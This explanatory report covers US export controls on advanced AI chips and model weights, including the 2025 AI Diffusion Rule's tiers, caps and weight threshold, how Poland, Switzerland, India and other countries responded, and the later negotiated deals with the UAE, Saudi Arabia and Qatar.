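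Companies with national status also had to give BIS a list of their customers and show that they could verify that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. CSIS expected companies in the middle group to find the requirements harder to meet than the big American cloud companies, which already ran similar security programs. Many companies in the middle group had also bought Chinese networking equipment because it was cheaper.

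The text is unclear about whether a company's government had to be involved. Under one passage, American officials "may" seek assurances from the government before granting national status. Another passage required an arrangement between the two governments for a company to be eligible. If either government later ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the company's status. A company could meet every technical requirement and still lose access because of a diplomatic dispute, as Indian buyers had in 1998.

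Companies with universal status had limits in the form of percentages:

- At least 75% of the company's AI computing power had to be in top-tier countries, including the United States.
- No more than 7% could be in any one middle-group country.
- An American company had to keep at least 50% in the United States. Companies from the other 18 countries had no such minimum at home.

The percentages applied to the combined TPP of all advanced AI chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. They were close to the industry's overall distribution of computing capacity at the time. According to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by CSIS, more than half of AI data center capacity was in the United States and more than three-quarters was in the top tier. The limits would have mattered most to companies whose plans differed from that distribution. Oracle, which planned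 to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, would probably have exceeded the 7% limit there.

### A 100,000-chip data center, built two ways

Suppose a Brazilian company wants to open a data center in Brazil with 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Under the small-order exception it can buy 1,700 a year, so filling the building would take 59 years. With a license under the national allocation it can buy at most 50,000, and that many only if no other buyer in Brazil has already received a license. If the Brazilian government gives assurances and BIS doubles the allocation, the company can just about fill the building, but this leaves nothing for other licensed buyers in Brazil until 2028.

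National operator status suits the project much better. The limit at the end of 2025 is about 100,000 H100s, and the rest of the allocation stays available to others. The company would still have to follow the schedule as it builds. If BIS approved it in the second quarter of 2025, the company could install 60,000 chips at first, 80,000 by the third quarter and the rest in the fourth. It would also need to pass the security review, remove any Chinese equipment that BIS objected to and probably wait for the Brazilian and US governments to reach an arrangement.

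Now suppose that an American cloud company with universal status builds the same data center. It needs no separate approval for Brazil, but it must give BIS 180 days' notice before the first chips arrive. The harder condition is the 7% limit:

100,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1.43 million

The company must own the equivalent of at least 1.43 million H100s worldwide. At least 1.07 million of them must be in top-tier countries, including at least 714,000 in the United States. A company with a million H100s could install only 70,000 in Brazil.

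The company's data centers in other middle-group countries also limit what it can build in Brazil. If it already has 7% of its computing power in each of three such countries, it has used 21 of the 25 percentage points allowed for the whole group. That leaves 4% for Brazil, so the company would need 2.5 million H100s worldwide to put 100,000 there. Only the very largest cloud companies could have considered a project of this size, and they would have had to choose among the countries that wanted one.

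Brazilian customers could rent computing power in either data center. But neither owner could train a model there above the rule's 10^26-operation threshold without permission from BIS, because approved operators could do such training only in top-tier countries. The rule therefore allowed Brazil to host a very large data center but would have kept the most advanced training elsewhere.

### The control on model weights

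The rule also imposed what the National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) calls the first export controls on AI models. These covered a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and can remove its safeguards more easily than an ordinary user could. BIS considered weights more dangerous to export than chips because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly, and the copies can't be recovered.

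A license was necessary for the weights of any "closed" model, meaning one whose developer had not published them, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. The rule gave a way to count the operations for a simple model:

training operations = 6 × number of weights × number of data points

Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a piece of data and about four more when training then corrects the model. For a language model, each piece of data is a token, which is a word or part of a word. A language model with one trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

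The total included the computation used for later fine-tuning and, in some cases, for generating artificial training data. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations that produced the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. Without these requirements, a developer could have stayed under the threshold by training one large model on another's output.

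BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models below it were already used and stored around the world, so controlling them would have achieved little. CSIS places GPT-4 and other leading models of the time at about 10^25, a tenth of the threshold. Government experts expected models at 10^26 to be much more useful to people planning attacks. BIS acknowledged that training computation was only a proxy for what a model can do and that better measures might be developed.

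Companies from the top tier could keep controlled model weights in any country outside the most restricted group if the site met certain security requirements. BIS presumed it would deny license applications for companies from the middle group. The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, so a bank in Kenya could have kept using the best American models that way, but could not have had a copy on its own servers.

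The control also reached models that foreign companies trained abroad, if they used chips under American jurisdiction. Suppose a Brazilian developer had gathered the whole national allocation of 50,000 H100s in one place. Those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full 8-bit speed, or in about two months at a fifth of that speed, so the cap on chips would not have stopped the developer from training a model covered by the control. But the developer would have needed an American license to send the weights to a customer in Chile, and BIS would have presumed denial.

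The developer could have avoided this by publishing the weights, since the rule exempted published models. BIS judged that open-weight models did more good than harm for the time being, and it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. CSIS warned that the exemption would push middle-group countries toward open models, where Chinese developers were already strong.

Published models also affected the threshold for closed ones. BIS saw no point in guarding a closed model when anyone could download a better one, so the threshold was the larger of two numbers:

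threshold = 10^26 operations, or the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever is higher

If someone published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, American companies could export closed models trained with up to that many operations without a license. Anyone, including a Chinese company, could have raised the threshold for American exporters by publishing such a model. Exporters could work out the current threshold using official guidance or ask BIS.

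BIS said the exemption covered closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the legal text set the threshold by training operations, not ability. If a developer had trained an excellent open model with only 5 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26. A closed model that was no better but had taken more than 10^26 operations to train would still have needed a license.

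### How fixed caps tighten

The threshold for weights could rise without any decision by BIS, but BIS fixed the national allocation through 2027 to make it predictable and planned to set later allocations in annual reviews. The Clinton administration, by contrast, had raised the Tier 3 limit for computers about every six months between July 1999 and January 2001 as chips improved.

CSIS illustrates the effect by converting the allocation into newer Nvidia chips. The 50,000 H100s become about 22,000 B200s, 13,200 GB300s or, on its estimate, 6,400 of the chips available in 2027. The small-order limit falls from 1,700 H100s to about 450 GB300s. Because TPP accounts for chip speed, 22,000 B200s have as much computing power by that measure as 50,000 H100s. A country's allocation would therefore have stayed the same in absolute terms but shrunk relative to the clusters that leading developers were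 building.

BIS's own numbers give a rough idea of how fast. It set the limits for national operators about 12 months behind the cluster size that it thought necessary for training the most advanced models. The limit for the end of 2025 therefore implies the size of a leading cluster at the end of 2024, and so on:

| Date | Leading cluster implied by BIS's schedule (H100s) | National allocation as a share of it |
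|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 100,000 | 50% |
| End of 2025 | 270,000 | 18% |
| End of 2026 | 320,000 | 16% |

The last row probably understates the problem, because the operator limit stayed flat through 2027 while BIS expected leading developers to keep increasing their computing power severalfold each year. If the leading cluster had only doubled each year after 2025, the allocation would have equaled about 9% of it at the end of 2026 and 5% at the end of 2027. National operators would also have fallen further behind in 2027, despite the stated aim of keeping them about a year behind.

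The percentage limits, by contrast, rose with a company's worldwide total. If the American cloud company in the Brazilian example had doubled its total from 1.43 million H100s to 2.86 million, its limit in Brazil would have risen from 100,000 to 200,000. A Brazilian company without operator status would still have been competing for a share of the same 50,000. As the industry grew, American companies would probably have owned a growing share of the computing power in the middle group, even if BIS had never changed the rule.

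## How countries in the middle group answered the 2025 rule

The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule four months after its announcement on January 13, 2025, and no country reached its cap. Any effect on the middle group therefore came from what governments and companies expected to happen. What they bought, built, negotiated or wrote into law is better evidence than the many public statements they made in those months, because protesting takes little effort.

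### The line through the EU single market

Ten of the European Union's 27 members, including Germany, France and Italy, were in the top tier. *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a European Parliament briefing for a debate on the rule, lists the 17 in the middle group: Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and all 13 countries that have joined the EU since 2004 (Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia).

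Goods cross borders inside the EU without customs checks, so a German dealer can sell an AI server to a Polish university almost as easily as to a German one. Under American law, the sale to Poland would have been a reexport to a middle-group country and would normally have needed a license, because the exception for small orders did not cover sales through distributors.

The European Commissioners for technology and trade objected on the day of the announcement. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* argued that the EU cooperated closely with the United States on security and was an economic opportunity for it, "not a security risk". Virkkunen also telephoned Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary. According to a written reply to the Polish parliament by Poland's deputy digital minister, Standerski (2025), she told Raimondo that discrimination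 between EU member states was incompatible with the single market and that all of them belonged in the top tier.

The EU's single market was a good reason to object to the rule, but it also made the objection harder for Washington to accept. If chips can move freely from Germany to Greece, an American official worried about diversion might conclude that Germany's controls are only as strong as Greece's, and restrict both. To address this, the Commission would have had to show that all 27 members were safe destinations.

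The Commission also had to keep the EU's members together, because the United States could have moved one or two of them to the top tier and left the rest in the middle. *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* (Bertuzzi and Pandiello, 2025) reported that in February the Commission was collecting comments for a single response and asking members to tell it about their own talks with Washington. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE supported a common position, and its *Response to US consultation on Export Control on advanced AI chips* (2025) asked for one top-tier listing for the whole EU.

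Lithuania worked through the European Commission and also approached Washington directly. In a short statement published by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, the three ministers objected that their countries were not on the regulations' top-tier list, warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market", and offered to work with both the Commission and the US administration.

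### Poland's campaign for the top tier

Poland held the rotating presidency of the EU Council at the time, and its government left a detailed record of its response. Standerski told parliament that his ministry knew of no American consultation with Poland before the announcement. On January 14, Polish officials met staff from the US embassy, who could not say which factors had kept Poland out of the top tier. Two days later, a State Department envoy suggested that the United States might review the decision, but gave no details.

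Polish officials then took the matter to the US Commerce Department, to American companies at the World Economic Forum in Davos and to two committees of the European Parliament. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital minister, raised it with Vice President JD Vance in Paris in February, according to a news report that GrayCyan reposted as *Poland hopes Trump will reverse Biden-era AI chip restrictions*. By March, Standerski saw "a big chance" that Poland would move up.

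Much of the Polish case was based on loyalty to the United States. In PTI's *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025), Polish technology organizations cited the American soldiers in Poland, the country's large purchases of American weapons and its part in the missions in Afghanistan and Iraq. This addressed BIS's criterion of shared security interests, but did not show that Poland could stop chips from being diverted to China.

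Members of the Polish parliament raised that second point. One asked whether the ministry had prepared any controls to show the Americans as a guarantee. Standerski answered that officials were analyzing the rule and would submit Poland's position by May 15. Another member asked whether the limits might be a response to Poland's failure to pass a law excluding "high-risk suppliers" from its networks, a term that European governments mostly use for Chinese equipment makers. Standerski (2025) described Poland's cybersecurity spending and response teams but did not address the question about suppliers. The government's choice to lobby before it legislated was understandable, since American officials would not tell it which reform might help.

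The cap was no immediate obstacle for Poland. The country had about 5,000 advanced AI chips in January 2025, mostly in universities and research centers, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025) from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM). PISM thought 50,000 chips would probably be enough to train an effective generative model, but not a leading one in the long term. Standerski expected Poland to use less than 10% of its allocation in 2025, even while doubling its publicly funded computing capacity. In remarks quoted in CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland's long-term tech planning*, he objected to the uncertainty. The limits ran to 2027 and a new administration could change them entirely, which made it hard to plan public purchases over several years.

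### Switzerland, India and Israel

Switzerland also struggled to find out why it was in the middle group. Guy Parmelin, the economics minister, asked whether the Americans had security concerns or wanted to slow Swiss development, as quoted in Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. The Swiss nonprofit CH++ calculated that Switzerland's allocation was about 16,500 of the newest chips, and that the country's 20 largest companies could easily use 60% of them.

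Swissinfo compared the allocation with the national supercomputer, Alps, which has 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. The comparison makes the allocation look smaller than it was, because the two figures refer to different generations of chip. A Grace Hopper has about the same total processing performance as an H100, so a second Alps would have used about 22% of the Swiss allocation. The supercomputing center had enough chips for the time being but worried about an upgrade between 2028 and 2032, years for which the rule set no allocation. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs an AI center at the federal technology institute in Lausanne, said planning was impossible "if you don't even know if your orders will be realised".

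Besides protesting, the Swiss government hired the Washington law firm Akin Gump to help it get full access to AI chips. Its economic secretariat confirmed the hire in April 2025, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*. The rule helped to cause this expense but may not have been the only reason for it, since Swiss newspapers reported that the contract also provided for lobbying against the new American tariff of 31% on Swiss goods.

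An Indian official quoted in Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?* called the limits "not an immediate crisis." The government planned to bring them up through the technology partnership run by the Indian and American national security advisers. The broader Indian objection was that the rule would discourage American companies from building data centers in India and make it harder to develop models there.

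Indian analysts and industry disagreed about how soon the cap would limit India's chip purchases. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025) argues that India could have bought all the chips it wanted for the next few years. But an executive from an American chip company, which stood to gain from higher limits, expected India to reach the cap soon because it allowed only about 17,000 next-generation chips. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) quotes this forecast from an April 2025 meeting of officials and companies.

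Takshashila's estimate is right for the demand that existed, and the executive's is plausible if companies carried out their announced plans. The Indian government was then sourcing about 10,000 chips for its national AI program. Reliance Industries had announced a three-gigawatt data center campus in Gujarat, which CSIS lists among the projects at risk. An H100 uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, so three gigawatts could run about two million H100s. That is 40 times the national allocation and six times the 2027 limit for an approved Indian operator.

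India sought better terms as part of its wider relationship with the United States. In February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Donald Trump agreed to draw up a plan for more American AI infrastructure in India. At the April meeting, participants accepted the aim of stopping smuggling but wanted caps that reflected a country's population, its use of AI and its "friendliness" to the United States. Later that month, unnamed sources told an Indian news agency that the government would probably seek, as part of a trade agreement, the same access to technology as Australia, Britain and Japan (OrissaPOST, *India may seek parity with US on tech access*, 2025).

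Israel, too, complained about its exclusion from the top tier, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The paper described Israel as a low risk for smuggling and recommended moving it to the top tier. It also called Israel and India natural allies of the Trump administration, so both had some reason to expect better terms.

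### Whether buyers could have turned to China

American companies warned that the rule would help their Chinese competitors. Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to relax the limits for Poland, Switzerland, Greece, India, Israel and several other countries, arguing that they might otherwise turn to suppliers such as China (Polish Radio, *Microsoft urges U.S. to ease AI chip export restrictions for Poland*, 2025). Oracle predicted that the rule would give Chinese companies most of the global market for AI and AI chips.

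Nvidia called the rule a "sweeping overreach" that would restrict technology already found in gaming computers. The complaint about gaming computers was weak because the rule exempted their chips. Nvidia's broader objection, Takshashila reports, was that the rule would damage American competitiveness without improving security.

All three companies had money at stake. Nvidia would have sold fewer chips, and the rule threatened Oracle's plans in Malaysia. The rule could have both hurt and helped Microsoft. The 7% limit would have constrained its data centers abroad, but CSIS expected the rule to drive customers in the middle group toward the big American cloud companies, because local competitors would have had trouble getting enough chips.

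CSIS made a more careful argument than the companies did. It expected middle-group countries to buy all the American chips they could at first, and did not expect Huawei to replace Nvidia in the short term. But these countries would resent a rule that deliberately kept them a generation behind, and would worry that Washington might tighten it. The richer ones would then invest in simpler chips of their own, good enough for most applications, and build on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. CSIS thought these countries would gradually drift away from American control without formally aligning with Beijing.

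Chinese chips could have filled the gap in 2025 only if China had produced far more than it needed itself. CSIS cites a projection that Huawei would have produced 1.8 million of its Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of that year, while American companies would deploy 14.3 million AI chips in the United States alone. A 910B performs 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, compared with about 990 trillion for an H100 at 16 bits. Even at the higher figure, matching the two million H100s that could fill the Reliance campus would take nearly five million 910Bs. The 910C is roughly twice as fast, but even 1.8 million of them would not have been enough. A campus of that size would take years to fill, but Huawei would have had many other customers in the meantime, most of them Chinese.

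Buyers would also have had to be willing to switch to Ascend chips. CSIS cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that only two of 263 AI models with known hardware used them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips. A foreign company that switched would have had to rewrite software and retrain staff to use a slower chip that many Chinese developers avoided. Smaller buyers in the middle group had even less reason to switch, because they could use the small-order exception.

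The argument about models is stronger, because one published Chinese model can serve any number of countries. DeepSeek released its R1 model a week after the rule came out. Business Standard reported that India's technology minister said within days that Indian servers would host DeepSeek's model. He did not connect this with the rule, however, and R1 was attractive anyway because it was cheap and capable, and developers in top-tier countries adopted it too.

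Using open-weight models also only partly avoids chip controls, because running them at scale still requires chips. American models remained available online. At the April meeting in India, participants wanted more American open-weight models and an assurance that these would be exempt from export controls. They hoped this would keep Indian developers from relying on models they trusted less. This supports CSIS's point that fear of future controls can influence which models developers choose, but it suggests that the United States could have kept many of those developers by publishing good models of its own.

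### The case for keeping country tiers

The Carnegie Endowment published its defense of tiers on May 8, 2025, when the administration was already preparing to repeal the rule. It argued mainly that a worldwide system would spare the United States from chasing smugglers from one region to the next. After the United States required licenses for the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. If Washington added restrictions there, smugglers could move on to India or Latin America.

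The Carnegie analysts also doubted that separate agreements could replace tiers. The Commerce and State departments lacked the staff to handle the dozens of negotiations and thousands of license decisions that would be required. The Biden administration had taken months to help arrange one deal between Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. With default terms for most countries, officials could concentrate on the difficult cases.

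They would have changed the rule considerably:

- The top tier would grow to include Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the entire EU, including Poland.
- India would get a higher limit, and could raise it further through an agreement.
- Washington would say openly that a middle-group country could move to the top tier.
- Cloud companies would no longer face the 7% limit for each country, though most of their computing power would still have to be in the United States and allied countries.
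- The limit for small orders without a license would fall from 1,700 H100s to about 300, because the higher figure made it easy to collect chips through shell companies. It would then double each year for three years, to 2,400.

These changes would have met most of the Polish, Swiss and Israeli objections. But with the smaller exception, more universities and companies in the remaining middle-group countries would have needed licenses from BIS.

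The Carnegie analysts also wanted to use chips as leverage. In return for better access, India might lower its trade barriers, buy less Russian oil and gas, and act against chip smuggling. They advised Washington not to specify the exact requirements for moving up, so that American officials could bargain. That would have preserved the uncertainty that Standerski and Salathé complained about. CSIS, which was more critical of the rule, recommended clear requirements for promotion and higher limits for countries that had already invested heavily. A published standard would serve middle-group countries better, since a government could decide whether the reforms were worthwhile before undertaking them. It would also leave Washington with less to bargain with, which may be why neither administration offered one.

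### What the four months changed

The protests may have helped to end the rule. BIS gave two reasons for withdrawing it: the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", and it would have burdened American companies, which had lobbied hard. It is not clear how much either reason influenced the decision.

Polish politicians nevertheless competed for the credit. Gawkowski cited the government's months of lobbying, while Karol Nawrocki, then a presidential candidate, cited his own meetings in Washington. The Washington Times (2025), which took Nawrocki's side, quoted a White House spokesman who confirmed that Nawrocki had urged repeal. That statement does not show that he brought it about, and in Polish Radio's *US to lift AI chip export restrictions for Poland and other allies* (2025), a correspondent noted reports in April that Trump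 wanted to use chip policy in trade negotiations.

Chip purchases are harder to interpret. By the end of January 2025, companies had offered India's shared national facility 18,693 GPUs, the chips used for most AI work, according to Rediff's *India's AI Ambitions*. By May 30 the total had passed 34,000, according to *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), from India's Ministry of Electronics and IT. Some suppliers may have hurried to buy before the caps took effect, but India had funded the program before the rule appeared, and the totals do not show when the suppliers bought their chips. Takshashila suggests that India's plan to develop its own GPU by 2029 could be a response to American controls, but offers no evidence that this rule prompted it. Poland's plans for new computing centers, which Standerski (2025) described to parliament in February, also show no sign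 that the rule changed them.

The EU made a larger commitment after the rule was rescinded. In its 2025 trade deal with the United States, it pledged to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and to prevent them from leaking to "destinations of concern", according to Digital Watch's *EU Parliament challenges US-EU Trade deal while rallying around digital autonomy*. The Brussels think tank CERRE argues in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) that Europe made such promises to avoid both higher tariffs and export controls. The January rule had shown EU governments that the United States was willing to restrict them, so it may have contributed to the pledge. But the threat of a 30% tariff was more immediate and could explain the pledge on its own. In either case, the EU responded to American pressure by promising to buy more American chips, the opposite of what Microsoft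 and Oracle had predicted.

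## Access by negotiation: the Gulf agreements and the US export program

The AI Diffusion Rule would have given the United Arab Emirates (UAE) the same national allocation as Yemen, with no published way into the top tier. After abandoning the rule, the Trump administration negotiated with individual governments. The UAE has gained a great deal from this. In late 2023 its buyers needed a license for every advanced AI chip, but since July 2026 its government and a short list of companies have not needed one.

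### The United Arab Emirates

The October 2023 license requirement covered the UAE because the country was in group D:4, for missile technology. BIS presumed approval for buyers without a Chinese parent company, but large sales still depended on diplomacy. G42, which leads the UAE's AI plans, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as part of its 2024 partnership with Microsoft.

The two governments announced much larger plans in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned five-gigawatt campus, starting with a one-gigawatt data center, and a consortium of G42 and American partners. According to press reports, the UAE planned to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with about a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The UAE also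 promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, one gigawatt could run about 670,000 H100s. That is 13 times the national allocation in the rule that BIS had abandoned two days earlier.

Permission to buy the chips came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. That equals about 133,000 H100s by the conversion CSIS used for the 2025 caps.

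Then, on July 10, 2026, BIS moved the whole country. The rule, published in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took the UAE out of D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4, and put it in A:5, a group of close American partners. Under BIS's enforcement policy, that move would normally have ended the license requirement for everyone in the country except companies with a Chinese parent. BIS wrote an exception to keep the requirement and then exempted particular buyers:

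| Buyer in the UAE | Access to advanced AI chips | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license needed | None |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No license needed | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license needed | None |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | License needed, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications | None |
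| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | License needed, unless BIS adds the company to the list | |

*US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, corrects press reports that the rule had made chips, satellites and military goods license-free for the whole country. The UAE now has the country status of an ally, but for AI chips that status matters less than whether a company is on the list.

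G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 2027 or reapply to keep their approval. BIS does not specify what would make an Emirati firm American. The deadline puts the UAE's leading AI company in a weaker position in its own country than Amazon or Oracle, whose approvals have no end date.

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The rule does not require consulting the Defense or Energy departments, both of which could object to a computer sale under the ten-day notices of the 1990s. The 30-day limit helps companies that are planning data centers, but the criteria are broad. They cover American national security and foreign policy interests, and the applicant's ability and record in complying with export rules.

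### What the UAE gave in return

BIS justified the change partly by citing the UAE's own export controls. It described the country as a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods, and BIS has an export control officer stationed there. These controls are relevant to the risk of chips reaching China through the UAE, a busy trading hub.

The other reasons have little to do with diversion. BIS cited the UAE's help against Iran, including in the 2026 military campaign that the United States calls Operation Epic Fury, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also connects the announcement with the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran. The UAE's reward therefore does not show what other governments would gain from better export controls alone.

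The promise to MGX drew the most criticism. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews reposted. The investment does not prove that MGX received a favor, but BIS stated the promise in one sentence without explaining it, so outsiders cannot check whether MGX met a standard that another investor could meet.

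Combs (2026) reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some commentary on the rule inaccurate and argued that the new status would strengthen AI security. His company has an obvious interest in the outcome, but there is a case for his argument, because a company that can lose its place on a list has a reason to guard its chips well.

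### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia was also in D:4, and its AI company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In May 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply Humain with 18,000 GB300s as a first installment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department set Humain's limit at the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, the same as G42's and nearly twice that installment.

Some of the kingdom's new computing power is already in use. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported at the end of August that systems built on the MI355X, a chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD, were serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". In October Humain expanded its agreement with Nvidia by 84 megawatts of computing capacity, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing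 plan* (2026). The 84 megawatts would power about 56,000 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips with more total computing power. The July 2026 rule did not improve Saudi Arabia's country status, so Humain still needed licenses after the UAE's main companies no longer did.

Qatar waited longest for its chip agreement, which came on November 23, 2026, after it had signed an economic partnership with Trump in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) gives the terms. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) By the end of 2028, Commerce will authorize up to 100,000 advanced chips for Qatar's national AI company, QAI, and up to 200,000 for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. The agreement sets rules for physical security, remote access and customer checks, and BIS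 will monitor compliance.

Commerce values Qatar's economic partnership at $1.2 trillion or more. That is over five times what Qatar's economy produces in a year, so it cannot measure what Qatar will soon spend in the United States. The announcement gives only a maximum number of chips and does not name a model. At that maximum, Qatar would get six times the 2025 rule's national allocation if the chips are all comparable to the H100, and about 23 times if they are GB300s.

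In all three countries, American companies get a large part of the new capacity. They are to operate two-thirds of Qatar's chips and use about 60% of Humain's October expansion, and they hold most of the places on the UAE's list. The AI Diffusion Rule also favored large American cloud companies by letting them build in many countries under a single approval. The Gulf states have negotiated much higher quantities, but American companies are still favored.

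### Six to 18 months from promise to permission

| Permission | Months after May 2025 | Maximum quantity | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42, November 2025 | 6 | 35,000 GB300s | 133,000 |
| Humain, November 2025 | 6 | 35,000 GB300s | 133,000 |
| Approved buyers in the UAE, July 2026 | 14 | None | No limit |
| Qatar, November 2026 | 18 | 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028 | 300,000 to 1.1 million |

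Installing the chips takes even longer. The AMD systems in Saudi Arabia went into service about 15 months after the May 2025 announcements. The UAE's new status removed the need for licenses without setting a quantity, so it does not show how many chips have arrived there.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each of these countries 50,000 to 100,000 licensed H100s through 2027. Each approved national operator could have had up to 100,000 more by the end of 2025, rising to 270,000 a year later. G42's first authorization was larger than the operator limit for 2025 but only about half the limit for 2026, so with operator status G42 could have obtained more chips under the rule during 2026 than it negotiated. The UAE's access clearly exceeded the published limits only in July 2026, when the quantity limit for its main companies ended.

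That comparison favors the rule in one respect, because it assumes that BIS would have approved G42 promptly. Approval probably also required an arrangement between the two governments, so diplomacy could have delayed the project under either system.

Negotiation has mainly helped the companies that governments chose to negotiate for. Small buyers are worse off than they would have been under the small-order exception. A private hospital in Dubai or a start-up in Riyadh still needs a license for a single server of H100s, while the exception would have let each buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a license.

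### The American export program

Most countries don't have a company like G42 or a trillion-dollar investment fund, and the administration's main offer to them is a program to sell complete packages of American AI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, as Miller & Chevalier quote it, called for selling the whole range of American AI technology, from chips to technical standards, to any country that would join "America's AI alliance."

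President Trump ordered the program on July 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14320, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set it up. Commerce launched it on the deadline, October 21, according to *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* by the law firm Baker Botts. Its stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on AI from foreign adversaries.

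The U.S. Department of Commerce invited companies to apply to the export program from April 1 to June 30, 2026, in *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). Companies had to form consortia that could each supply hardware, data services, models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications. Commerce named the first 33 consortia on November 16, almost 16 months after the executive order.

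American diplomats will now offer these packages to foreign governments and companies from what officials call a "menu". The software company Salesforce leads one package, made up of AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) lists the benefits for a chosen package: priority in talks between governments, faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal without offering a full package.

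So far, no countries have joined the program, only companies. Choosing a package does not give a foreign government a new export status. Exports that need a license must still be reviewed, though the faster review could save the buyer weeks or months. A buyer in a country that needs no license gains mainly the diplomatic help and perhaps cheaper credit.

Pax Silica, a group of supply-chain agreements that the State Department runs, is the closest thing to an alliance with members. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain and Australia signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and Qatar, the UAE and India joined early in 2026. Members promise to cooperate on securing the supply of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. In August 2026 the State Department launched a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of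 AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

Membership in Pax Silica does not guarantee access to chips. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a license requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, a founding signatory, because it considered the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The UAE and Qatar got better access after they joined, but both had been negotiating over technology or investment since at least May 2025, well before Pax Silica existed.

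Supporters of the two programs see them as a way to spread American technology before China can spread its own. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that American standards will spread abroad with the products. The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, also wants "rigorous and consistent security rules" for exports, to keep adversaries from getting chips and cloud computing. Separate negotiations make consistency harder, since each government will ask for exceptions.

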